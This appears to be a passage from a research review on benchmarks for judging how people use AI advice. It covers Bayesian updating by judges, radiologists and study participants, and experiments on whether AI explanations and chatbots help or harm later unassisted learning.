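| Cost of a missed illness | Current AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 |
| 3 | 220 | 220 |
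| 4 | 240 | 280 |

The choice between them depends on whether a missed illness is more than three times as bad as a needless biopsy, which the clinic cannot determine with any statistical method.

The same paper defines a worst-case value, the smallest gain that a signal offers at any threshold. This is too strict to be useful over the full range of thresholds. For the clinic's flag it is zero, because the flag never changes the decision if the threshold is below 3% or above 53%. To get an informative answer, researchers have to narrow the range, which again means assuming something about payoffs. But a range is easier to defend than a single number. For example, doctors who can't agree whether a missed illness is three or ten times as bad as a needless biopsy can still conclude that they should follow the current AI's flags, unless they have information that the AI lacks.

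### Information missing from the records

People who make decisions for a living often know more than the data contain. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives examples from Harris County, Texas, where researchers read the reasons judges wrote for some of their decisions. The judges cited errors in the court forms, crimes in other counties that were missing from the data, and details that came up only at the hearing. Knowing that a defendant had been in custody elsewhere influenced one judge's decision to grant a personal bond, a form of release without money up front.

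Some unexplained decisions may have no such reason behind them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that when people overrule an algorithm, it is unclear whether they are adding valuable private information or bringing back human bias and error.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when a researcher can identify a judge's prediction mistakes without knowing the judge's payoffs or private information. The researcher sees each defendant's record, whether the judge released them, and whether those released returned to court. Nobody can observe whether the detained defendants would have returned if released.

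Without further assumptions, the researcher can't identify any mistakes. The judge might weigh errors differently for every type of defendant, or might have private information that reveals exactly who will fail to appear. Rambachan shows that two assumptions together make mistakes detectable:

- Some recorded characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's payoffs. For example, the researcher might allow that a judge's payoffs depend on a defendant's race, but assume that earlier missed court dates matter only as evidence of risk.
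- The data limit how risky the detained defendants could have been. Random assignment of cases to judges can provide such a limit.

For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants with a certain kind of record, and 20% of those released, or 18% of the whole group, fail to appear. Even if the 10% who were detained would all have failed to appear, the total could not exceed 28%. A stricter judge releases 60% of similar defendants, and 15% of those released, or 9% of the group, fail to appear. The 40% whom this judge detained can account for at most the remaining 19 percentage points, so at most 19/40, or about 48%, of them would have failed to appear.

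Suppose the stricter judge also released defendants of the same race with a different kind of record, and 55% of them failed to appear. Under the first assumption, the judge applies the same risk threshold to both groups. Private information can move individual defendants to either side of the threshold, but everyone released should still be at or below it and everyone detained at or above it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, a released group therefore can't turn out riskier than a detained one. This judge has ranked the two groups in the wrong order, and private information can't explain the error.

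Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes about who would fail to appear. These judges responded too weakly to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. Letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases improved the worst-case result by up to 20%, on a measure that combined missed court dates with detentions. Letting it decide all cases could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on the relative weight given to missed court dates and detentions.

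This is stronger evidence than a direct comparison with an algorithm. By Rambachan's account, Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison required all judges to have equally good private information and the same payoffs, which also had to be the same for every defendant. *Man and machine* reports that they did account for the missing outcomes, by using the random assignment of judges and simulating several possibilities for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

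Rambachan's test still depends on what the researcher assumes about the judge's payoffs. If a researcher wrongly assumes that age matters only as evidence of risk, a judge who is deliberately lenient towards young defendants may look like a poor predictor. Rambachan recommends repeating the test under different assumptions. Researchers may also exclude characteristics from the payoffs because they ought not to affect them, for example on legal grounds. A judge can then fail the test by predicting badly or by pursuing a forbidden goal, and better risk estimates would help only with bad predictions.

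AI advice makes the assumption harder to defend. To apply the test to judges who see recommendations, a researcher would have to decide whether a recommendation is only evidence about the defendant or also changes the consequences of an error for the judge. Albright's results make it risky to assume that the recommendation is only evidence.

In an experiment, researchers can account for private information by asking people for their own judgement first. Guo and colleagues treat that first answer as one of the ideal agent's signals, so the benchmark includes the knowledge behind it. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strong the person's evidence was. Suppose the doctor sees signs of health in two of the clinic's patients. The first patient's signs are twice as likely in a healthy person as in a sick one, and the second patient's are 20 times as likely. Without the AI, the doctor would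 biopsy neither. If the AI then flags both, the chance of illness is 36% for the first patient and 5% for the second, so the doctor should biopsy only the first. An agent who sees only the flags and the doctor's two identical answers can't tell the patients apart, so the doctor may beat the benchmark. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would largely solve this.

When researchers can't ask people what they know, *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests using their decisions as a stand-in. The researcher compares an ideal agent who has only the AI's data with one who also sees people's decisions. If the second agent does better, the decisions contain information that the AI's data lack, and the second agent's payoff becomes the benchmark. In the clinic example, a doctor who reads the notes rejects 34 flags, all for healthy patients. Seeing those rejections lowers the ideal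 agent's loss from 240 to 206, and the doctor meets this new benchmark exactly.

A doctor who never opens the notes will follow every flag, so those decisions add no information beyond the flags. The benchmark then stays at 240, and this doctor meets it. The method can detect only information that affected people's decisions, so it can't be used to show that someone ignored other useful information. Decisions can also be informative and still be bad. If a doctor tended to refuse biopsies for frightened patients, and frightened patients were more often ill, the refusals would help an ideal agent predict illness even though each one made the doctor's results worse.

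### Estimating the benchmark from a sample

The clinic's table gives the ideal agent exact probabilities. Researchers usually have to estimate them from a limited number of cases, and the benchmark depends on how they do it. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound.

For the upper bound, they treat the sample as the truth, as if the agent had memorized every case. If each of the clinic's 1,000 patients has unique notes, this agent has a total loss of zero. But it has overfitted, meaning it has learned the accidents of the sample as if they were general rules, and it would do much worse with the next 1,000 patients.

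For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and let the agent choose one action for each group. If the only groups are flagged and cleared patients, the agent's loss is 240. An agent who understood the notes would have a loss of 206, which lies between the two bounds. A doctor with the same loss would be 206 worse than the ideal by one estimate and 34 better by the other.

Using more groups brings the lower estimate closer to the truth, but groups that are too small cause overfitting again. Researchers can guard against this by learning the best action for each group from one part of the data and testing it on the rest. *Explanations are a Means to an End* accepts a grouping only if the agent's average score on the cases it learned from is less than 0.01 higher than its average score on the rest.

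The main figures in Guo and colleagues' three re-analyses use the upper bound, so they show people's shortfall at its largest.

Grouping creates a different problem when people see more than the ideal agent does. Someone who reads a whole hotel review can use details that are lost when the researcher groups it with similar reviews, so even an imperfect reader might outperform the ideal agent. *Explanations are a Means to an End* therefore recommends that participants see the grouped information too. This is easy enough with a few numbers or categories but harder with images. The paper's example of grouped information for images is a composite of several overlaid pictures, and people don't read X-rays that way.

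## Whether experiments show that people misuse AI advice

Suppose the clinic's doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, sees the AI's flag, and raises the estimate to 27%. Bayes' rule gives 53%. The doctor may have given a strong signal too little weight, or may have updated correctly from a different belief about the AI's accuracy. If the doctor believes the AI flags 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, a flag is 1.5 times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1.5 to 4, or 27%. We can't tell from the final estimate alone which of the two happened.

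The problem doesn't arise when people know every probability. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) re-analysed older experiments in which people saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and judged which cage it was. Participants knew the mix of balls in each cage and the chance of each cage being used, so there was one Bayesian answer. Their chance of choosing the right cage was over 96% of an ideal agent's. That percentage overstates their skill, since tossing a coin would score at least 50%, and Mu and colleagues found marked differences between people. Still, the result suggests that many people choose well when they know all the relevant probabilities.

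### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

People who get advice from an AI rarely have such complete information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, such as lab results and the treating doctor's notes, and whether they saw an AI's predictions. The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition. The radiologists reported their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

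The researchers needed readings of the same X-ray with and without the AI to see how a radiologist's belief about a particular patient changes. 33 radiologists read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read X-rays of 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 read each patient's X-ray only once.

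Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai. A condition counts as present if the average probability they gave it is above 50%.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If one picks a patient with the condition and a patient without it at random, the AI had an 85% chance of giving the first a higher probability. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own reached 88%, so there was something to gain from using both. But the radiologists didn't gain it. The table shows how far their reported probabilities were from the AI's prediction and from the experts' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1:

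| | Distance from the AI's prediction | Distance from the experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| Change when the AI is added | −0.040 | +0.003 (not significant) |
| Change when the history is added | −0.001 (not significant) | −0.009 |

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they didn't ignore the AI. The average effect was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the predicted probability was in the middle range, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

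An ideal agent can disregard a prediction that adds nothing, so seeing a prediction never makes its expected results worse. Uncertain predictions did make the radiologists' results worse, so the radiologists were not doing Bayesian updating with correct beliefs about the AI. This doesn't show whether the updating or the beliefs were at fault, and Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the radiologists updated correctly from a wrong mental model of the AI.

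### Underweighting and double counting

To describe what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues use a generalisation of Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether proposed:

log(odds after advice) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the advice) + d × log(odds before advice)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the advice when the condition is present divided by its probability when the condition is absent. For the clinic's flag, it is 4.5. Under Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. If b is larger than d, the person gives the AI too much weight, which is automation bias.

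They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. If b were 0.26 and d were 1, the doctor would treat a flag as only 4.5^0.26 ≈ 1.5 times as likely when the patient is ill as when the patient is not, and would put the chance of illness at 27%, like the doctor at the start of this section.

Underweighting alone can't explain why advice did harm. If d is 1 and the only error is a small b, a person's beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision the advice changes becomes the one the ideal agent would make. The harm requires a second error, which the researchers call *signal dependence neglect*: people treat the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both come from the same X-ray.

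For example, suppose a low-risk patient's odds of illness are 1 to 20. The doctor sees a shadow on the scan that is three times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, which raises the odds to 3 to 20, or 13%. That is below the clinic's 20% threshold for a biopsy. Then the AI flags the patient. If it flags everyone with such a shadow, the flag adds nothing to what the doctor has already seen, and the probability of illness is still 13%. A doctor who counts the flag as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4.5 to get 13.5 to 20, or 40%, and orders a needless biopsy.

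The two errors can partly cancel out. A doctor who counts the shadow twice but gives the flag a weight of only 0.26 gets odds of about 4.4 to 20, or 18%, and correctly decides against the biopsy. Training that only taught this doctor to trust the AI more would make the decision worse.

People who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60%, and the AI predicts 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is twice the usual rate. But the prediction comes from the same X-ray and is much lower than the radiologist's estimate, so it should probably lower that estimate. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates after predictions between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal agent would have lowered them.

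Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the change in belief:

| Change in belief if one ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Actual effect of seeing the AI | Effect for an ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | 0.095 closer to the experts | 0.208 closer |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | 0.032 further away | 0.010 closer |
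| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 0.042 further away | 0.085 closer |

Their model with both errors fitted the data better than two models in which radiologists took the overlap into account. They also considered a defensive rule, under which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, perhaps for fear of liability. This rule can't fully explain the radiologists' estimates, because they lowered them when the AI gave a condition a very low probability.

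The evidence for double counting is firmer than the evidence for underweighting the AI. The radiologists' stated probabilities didn't always match how often the conditions were present. When the researchers corrected for this, the model with double counting still fitted best, but the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. On that analysis, radiologists gave both sources too little weight and hardly favoured their own reading.

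### What the radiologists could have known

The radiologists had useful information available and didn't benefit from it. For a defender of the rational-agent benchmark, that practical result holds whatever its cause. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, working from the experimental results directly and not from their model of belief. In the best arrangement, the AI alone or a radiologist alone decides most cases, and few go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. A hospital could adopt this arrangement even if every radiologist had reasoned perfectly from mistaken assumptions.

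A critic can reply that the radiologists lacked the information they needed. They received published accuracy figures for the AI and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and were told that it used only the X-ray. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. But the instructions didn't tell them how often a condition is present when, say, the radiologist's estimate is 10% and the AI's is 40%. The researchers had to use machine learning on thousands of readings to estimate this, so the radiologists' failure to meet that benchmark isn't evidence that they were careless.

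The results also depend on which experts set the standard. If the standard is the consensus of the participating radiologists instead of the five from Mount Sinai, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the participants, and giving it less weight looks more sensible. That standard may favour participants, since it comes from people like them. The AI's average effect also varies with the standard, from a slight improvement (0.006 closer to the experts' average probability) to a slight worsening (0.019 further from the consensus of participants who saw only the X-ray). Agarwal and colleagues report that the pattern of gains and losses was similar under the alternatives they tried.

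The scoring can also penalize honest uncertainty. If a condition has a 10% chance of being present, a radiologist who reports 0% will be 0.10 from the verdict on average, while one who honestly reports 10% will be 0.18 away. Advice that corrects overconfidence can therefore look harmful. The pattern remained after the researchers recalibrated the reports, which largely resolves this problem. They also found more wrong treatment decisions after uncertain predictions, but that measure counts a needless follow-up and a missed condition equally. The median radiologist acted as if a needless follow-up were only half as bad as a missed condition, so some of the extra "wrong" decisions may have been reasonable precautions.

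### Guessing ages with an AI of unknown reliability

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied AI advice that doesn't include a probability. The DGP, or data-generating process, is here the way the AI's advice depends on the truth. They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of initial and final beliefs. Bonus payments depended on the accuracy of either the initial or the final belief in one randomly chosen round.

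Participants' first beliefs were on the correct side of 50% for 61.8% of the photographs, and their final beliefs were for 66.2%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases.

On average, people hardly changed their beliefs when the recommendation confirmed an extreme belief, changed them a lot when it contradicted an extreme belief, and changed them only a little when they had been unsure. The table compares the last two patterns with Bayes' rule, assuming that people know the AI's true error rates and that its advice is independent of what they saw in the photograph. Given those error rates, the advice "Over 21" is 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under 21, and "Under 21" is four times as likely for someone under 21 as for someone over 21.

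| First belief that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Average final belief | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

By this benchmark, people changed their beliefs too little when they were unsure and too much when they had been nearly certain. Grether's rule, fitted to all the data, gives a weight of 0.51 to the AI and 0.78 to the first belief. This again looks like automation neglect, but the average does not show the overreaction by people who had been nearly certain.

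Kovach and colleagues therefore compared Grether's rule, with an added bias towards one answer, with rules that don't require people to know how reliable the advice is. Under the *contraction rule*, people move part of the way from their first belief to a fixed belief that represents the recommendation. Under *inertial updating*, they don't move at all if they already agree with the recommendation, and otherwise go part of the way to 50%. The estimated share was 56%, so someone at 10% who sees "Over 21" moves to about 32%. A flexible version replaces 50% with thresholds estimated from the data. The researchers fitted each rule to 70% of the data and tested it on the rest:

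| Rule | Free parameters | Mean squared error in the test | Share of predictable variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grether's rule with bias | 3 | 0.0402 | 42% |
| Contraction rule | 4 | 0.0336 | 91% |
| Inertial updating | 1 | 0.0336 | 91% |
| Flexible inertial updating | 3 | 0.0330 | 95% |

When the researchers sorted participants into two types, about a third were closer to Grether's rule and two thirds to flexible inertial updating.

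A defender of the benchmark can point out that, on average, beliefs above 62% barely changed when the AI answered "Over 21". Agreement from an AI that is right three times out of four is evidence, and Bayes' rule would raise a belief of 62% to about 82%. A critic can answer that the participants took the message literally. "More likely Over 21" means that the chance is above 50%, which someone at 62% already believes. Resource rationality might also excuse leaving the slider alone, since moving it takes effort, but even participants who kept an extreme belief that the AI had confirmed typically spent two more seconds on it.

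The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and that it recognised about 83% of people over 21 and about 70% of people under 21. These participants updated in much the same way as the rest, possibly because people don't know how to use such figures. But the figures also hardly changed their overall view of the AI. When asked afterwards how often it had been right, they answered 68% on average, against 67% in the other group. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether changing people's overall view of the AI would change how they update.

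In the flexible inertial model, participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher gave its advice about 3.4 percentage points more weight, while those who were ten points more confident in their own first beliefs gave it 2.8 points less. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that some apparent neglect of AI advice comes from a low opinion of the AI.

### When there is no single Bayesian answer

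Participants who knew nothing about the AI's reliability had no likelihood ratio to use in Bayes' rule. Kovach and colleagues point out that a unique Bayesian benchmark then requires further assumptions about how the person thinks the advice is generated.

The benchmark isn't unique for the informed group either. They knew how often the AI was right about people over 21 overall, but not about those over 21 who look 16. Calculating a Bayesian answer for them requires assuming that the advice is independent of what the participant saw. Agarwal and colleagues count this same assumption as an error when radiologists make it. The researchers in the X-ray study could estimate the dependence from their data, but the radiologists had no such data.

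Without the assumption, Bayes' rule allows almost any change in belief. Moving from 2.5% to 31.8% is correct for someone who thinks that, among young-looking people, the AI is 18 times as likely to say "Over 21" about those who are over 21 as about those who are not. Moving from 45% to 53% requires a ratio of only 1.4. A person could hold both views by believing that the AI rarely errs on clear faces and is little help with ambiguous ones.

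The remaining prediction is that a belief of exactly 0% or 100% should never change. Kovach and colleagues argue that people violate this prediction when they move far from extreme beliefs. Their argument depends on taking the slider literally, but someone who chooses 0% may just mean "very unlikely".

People may also be correcting their own overconfidence. Participants often reported near certainty, yet their first beliefs were right only 62% of the time. Someone who is nearly certain and then sees the AI disagree has good reason to doubt their own belief as well as the AI. Kovach and colleagues mention this self-doubt as a possible explanation, and calculate that revising a belief was most valuable when the belief was extreme and the recommendation contradicted it.

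### A benchmark from people's own expectations

Researchers can allow for different views of an AI by building the benchmark from each person's own view. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, did this with 240 people who used a simulated AI for three tasks. The AI's accuracy was 30% at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task, saw the correct answer after every trial, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

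Before each task, they also said how their estimate would change if the AI's first answer was right, and if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60% and expects to go to 68% after a right answer and 48% after a wrong one. This person holds the 60% about as firmly as if it came from four earlier trials. The Bayesian step after trial t is then

(outcome − current estimate) / (4 + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After a right answer in the first trial, the step is 0.4 / 5, or 8 percentage points, as the person predicted.

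People's estimates moved about half as far as these steps (0.52, with a standard error of 0.06). This is better evidence of an updating error than a comparison with the AI's true accuracy, because the standard is based on people's own expectations. But only about half of the trials passed the strictest checks on those expectations, and random noise in the expectations would by itself push the result below 1. Including more trials gave similar figures, from 0.47 to 0.49. The formula also assumes that every answer is equally informative, but someone who sees the AI get an easy question right has reason to change their estimate less.

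Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, since a rational user should start afresh with an unrelated task. The tasks were unrelated in their simulation, where they set each accuracy separately. But participants were using what looked like a single system, and had no way of knowing that its skill at grammar didn't predict its skill at planning trips.

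### A design that would separate the explanations

To tell bad updating from a different view of the AI, researchers would have to ask people for that view before giving advice. In the clinic, they could ask the doctor how many of 100 ill patients who look like this one the AI would flag, and how many of 100 healthy ones. They could then apply Bayes' rule to the doctor's own figures. For a patient with a 20% chance of illness before the flag, the possible results include these:

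| Doctor's view: AI flags this share of the ill / healthy | Bayes' rule with that view | Doctor's estimate after the flag | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% (correct) | 53% | 27% | Bad updating |
| 60% / 40% | 27% | 27% | Good updating from a mistaken view |
| 60% / 40% | 27% | 20% | Both |

The mistaken view is itself a fault only if the doctor had the evidence to form a better one.

The researchers should also randomly vary what people learn. One group would get only the AI's overall accuracy. Another would get local figures, meaning figures for cases like the present one, including how often patients are ill when the doctor's first estimate is 13% and the AI flags them. A third would practise with feedback. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need local figures, and propose testing feedback about the truth and about the AI's accuracy. If local figures or practice corrected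 people's answers, the main problem was probably their beliefs about the AI. If people knew the figures and still gave the wrong answer, they were updating their estimates badly. The researchers would need to check that each group's beliefs about the AI had actually changed. They would also need a group that never answers questions about the AI, since those questions may make people reason more carefully.

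## Explanations that help people learn

A doctor who reads an AI's explanation may diagnose later patients better, including those seen without the AI. Accuracy on assisted cases doesn't measure this learning and can be a poor guide to it. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance with AI was a systematic overestimate of how well they did afterwards on their own. Even *In Search of Verifiability*, which argues that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to check, limits that claim to the decision at hand.

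An explanation can teach someone about the task or about the AI. If the clinic's AI highlights a lesion's irregular border, the doctor may learn that irregular borders are a sign of illness, which is useful with or without the AI. If the AI keeps highlighting pen marks next to the lesion, the doctor may learn to distrust those flags. That knowledge is useless without the AI, so a test of unassisted decisions can't detect it. Researchers would need a later test in which people still get the AI's recommendations but no explanations.

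### Later tests without help

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals: one in a pretest, one under an experimental condition, and one in a final test without help. The AI was simulated and always right.

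The researchers measured learning as the rise in accuracy from pretest to final test, divided by the largest possible rise. Going from 50% to 60%, for instance, counts as 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. In each of three experiments, the same people tried one form of AI help and two comparison conditions without AI. In one, they were told only whether their answer was correct, and in the other they also got the explanation.

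| Form of AI help | People | Learning with AI help | Learning with verdict only | Learning with verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of AI help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than the bare verdict. A replication with new participants confirmed this. People who read that avocados are fatty still had to work out which meal to choose, and Gajos and Mamykina think this effort made them learn.

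The second experiment's results are harder to explain. People who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned nothing extra, yet they learned a lot when the same kind of explanation came with a verdict on their answer. They may have trusted the verdict more, since the instructions said the AI was right most of the time but not always. But people did learn from the AI's explanation when it came alone, so distrust can't be the whole reason.

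No single experiment compared the different forms of AI help. The first recruited mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid crowdworkers, although the replication used only volunteers and got the same result. The screen design may also have affected the results, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the right answer in the other designs. The final test came within minutes, so the results don't show how long the learning lasted.

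In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, first five times alone, then 14 times under one of five conditions, then five more times alone. The simulated AI was correct about 71% of the time.

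An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation compared that choice with another one. For example, the AI suggests pilates for Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers trained a model on lay people's answers to predict what many people would choose.

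| Condition | Accuracy in the 14 middle cases | Later accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 57% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation. The ordinary explanation's advantage over no AI was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A fifth group, which saw a contrast with a random alternative, reached 41%.

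The 14 assisted cases alone would have shown little difference between the ordinary explanation and the contrast with a predicted choice. Accuracy was about the same, and people accepted 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either one. Asking participants how competent they felt wouldn't have helped much, because their answers were unrelated to how much they had learned.

Buçinca and colleagues describe removing people with less than 20% accuracy from the groups with AI, but don't mention doing so in the group without it. This weakens comparisons with the no-AI group, because it could make all the AI groups look better. It doesn't affect the comparison between types of explanation.

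Other explanations have not measurably helped people learn. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) had 1,200 crowdworkers identify three similar species of wild bee in photos. Participants classified ten photos on their own, ten with AI help, and then ten more on their own. One of the six groups saw only the AI's prediction, and another saw the prediction and the AI's confidence. The other four also saw an explanation, which either marked visual features as relevant or showed similar photos. Every group did better with the AI, but none did noticeably better on the last ten photos than on the first ten.

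Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may have hidden some learning. Participants may also have had little left to learn, since they could look at a labelled example of each species throughout. Another possible reason is that the explanations of exercises stated facts people could reuse, while participants identifying bees had to infer the general rule from what the AI relied on in each photo.

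Explanations have a better record when people are trying to learn. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 1,200 participants practiced school mathematics problems and then took a test without help. People who had seen a language model's explanations did better than those who had seen only the correct answers, especially if they had tried the problems first.

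In a second experiment, people learned less from explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from correct explanations, but still more than from answers alone. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which incorrect explanations made people worse at the task, even when they no longer had the AI's help.

Researchers also need to separate the effect of explanations from that of practice. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), errors fell between practice and test by 11.3% among people who saw no explanation, 14.5% among those who saw explanations meant to be actionable, and 9.3% among those who saw empty ones. Without the group that saw no explanation, even the improvement with empty explanations would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

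### Learning when the AI fails

There is less evidence on whether people learn to recognise the AI's mistakes. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) told people how the AI behaved on particular groups of cases, including where it made systematic errors. These descriptions made people working with the AI more accurate overall, but did not consistently help them correct its errors. The more reliable effect was that people followed the AI more often on all the other cases. This is still useful, because knowing where an AI fails also gives people a reason to trust it elsewhere.

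Explanations of individual predictions may not give people such a general picture. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values for an input instead of a single value. These explanations helped people make decisions, but the study reports "limited transfer of understanding" to predicting what the AI would do. Someone who can't predict an AI's answers could still learn which ones to distrust, so a prediction test can't fully show what people learned from the explanations.

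### What using AI does to skill

Many more experiments compare people who used an AI with people who didn't. They show whether AI use affects skill, but not what explanations contribute, because a chatbot can also give hints, supply answers and write whole essays.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. While practising mathematics, some students used a standard chat interface to GPT-4, some used a version with safeguards for learning, and some had no AI. The standard version raised practice grades by 48%, but after they lost access, its users' grades were 17% lower than those of students who never had it. The safeguarded version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. But its users only matched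 the test scores of students who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers.

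A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, used an unaided pretest instead. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, but still significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification scored 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused this difference. The overall gap could also reflect lower effort rather than a loss of ability, since payment didn't depend on correct answers and people who had just had instant solutions may have been less willing to work.

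Another trial, reported by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). More students with AI than without it admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding them reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the later test.

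Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). So AI use doesn't generally seem to harm learning in experiments, but results vary widely. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes three more trials:

- Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz.
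- ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.
- In a surprise test after 45 days, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

How people use the AI may explain some of this variation. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI in ways meant to help them learn, for example through hints or written guidance. Four raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, students learned no more from a structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT, and written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report that requiring students to get three problems in a row right didn't by itself improve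 later learning, and that adding AI to this routine led to gains that were only marginally significant.

The chatbot findings most relevant to explanations are correlational. In two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people, Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found that people later did better alone if the assistant had explained the current state of the game, and worse if it had told them the next move. This fits Gajos and Mamykina's results, but people who ask for explanations may already be better or more motivated players.

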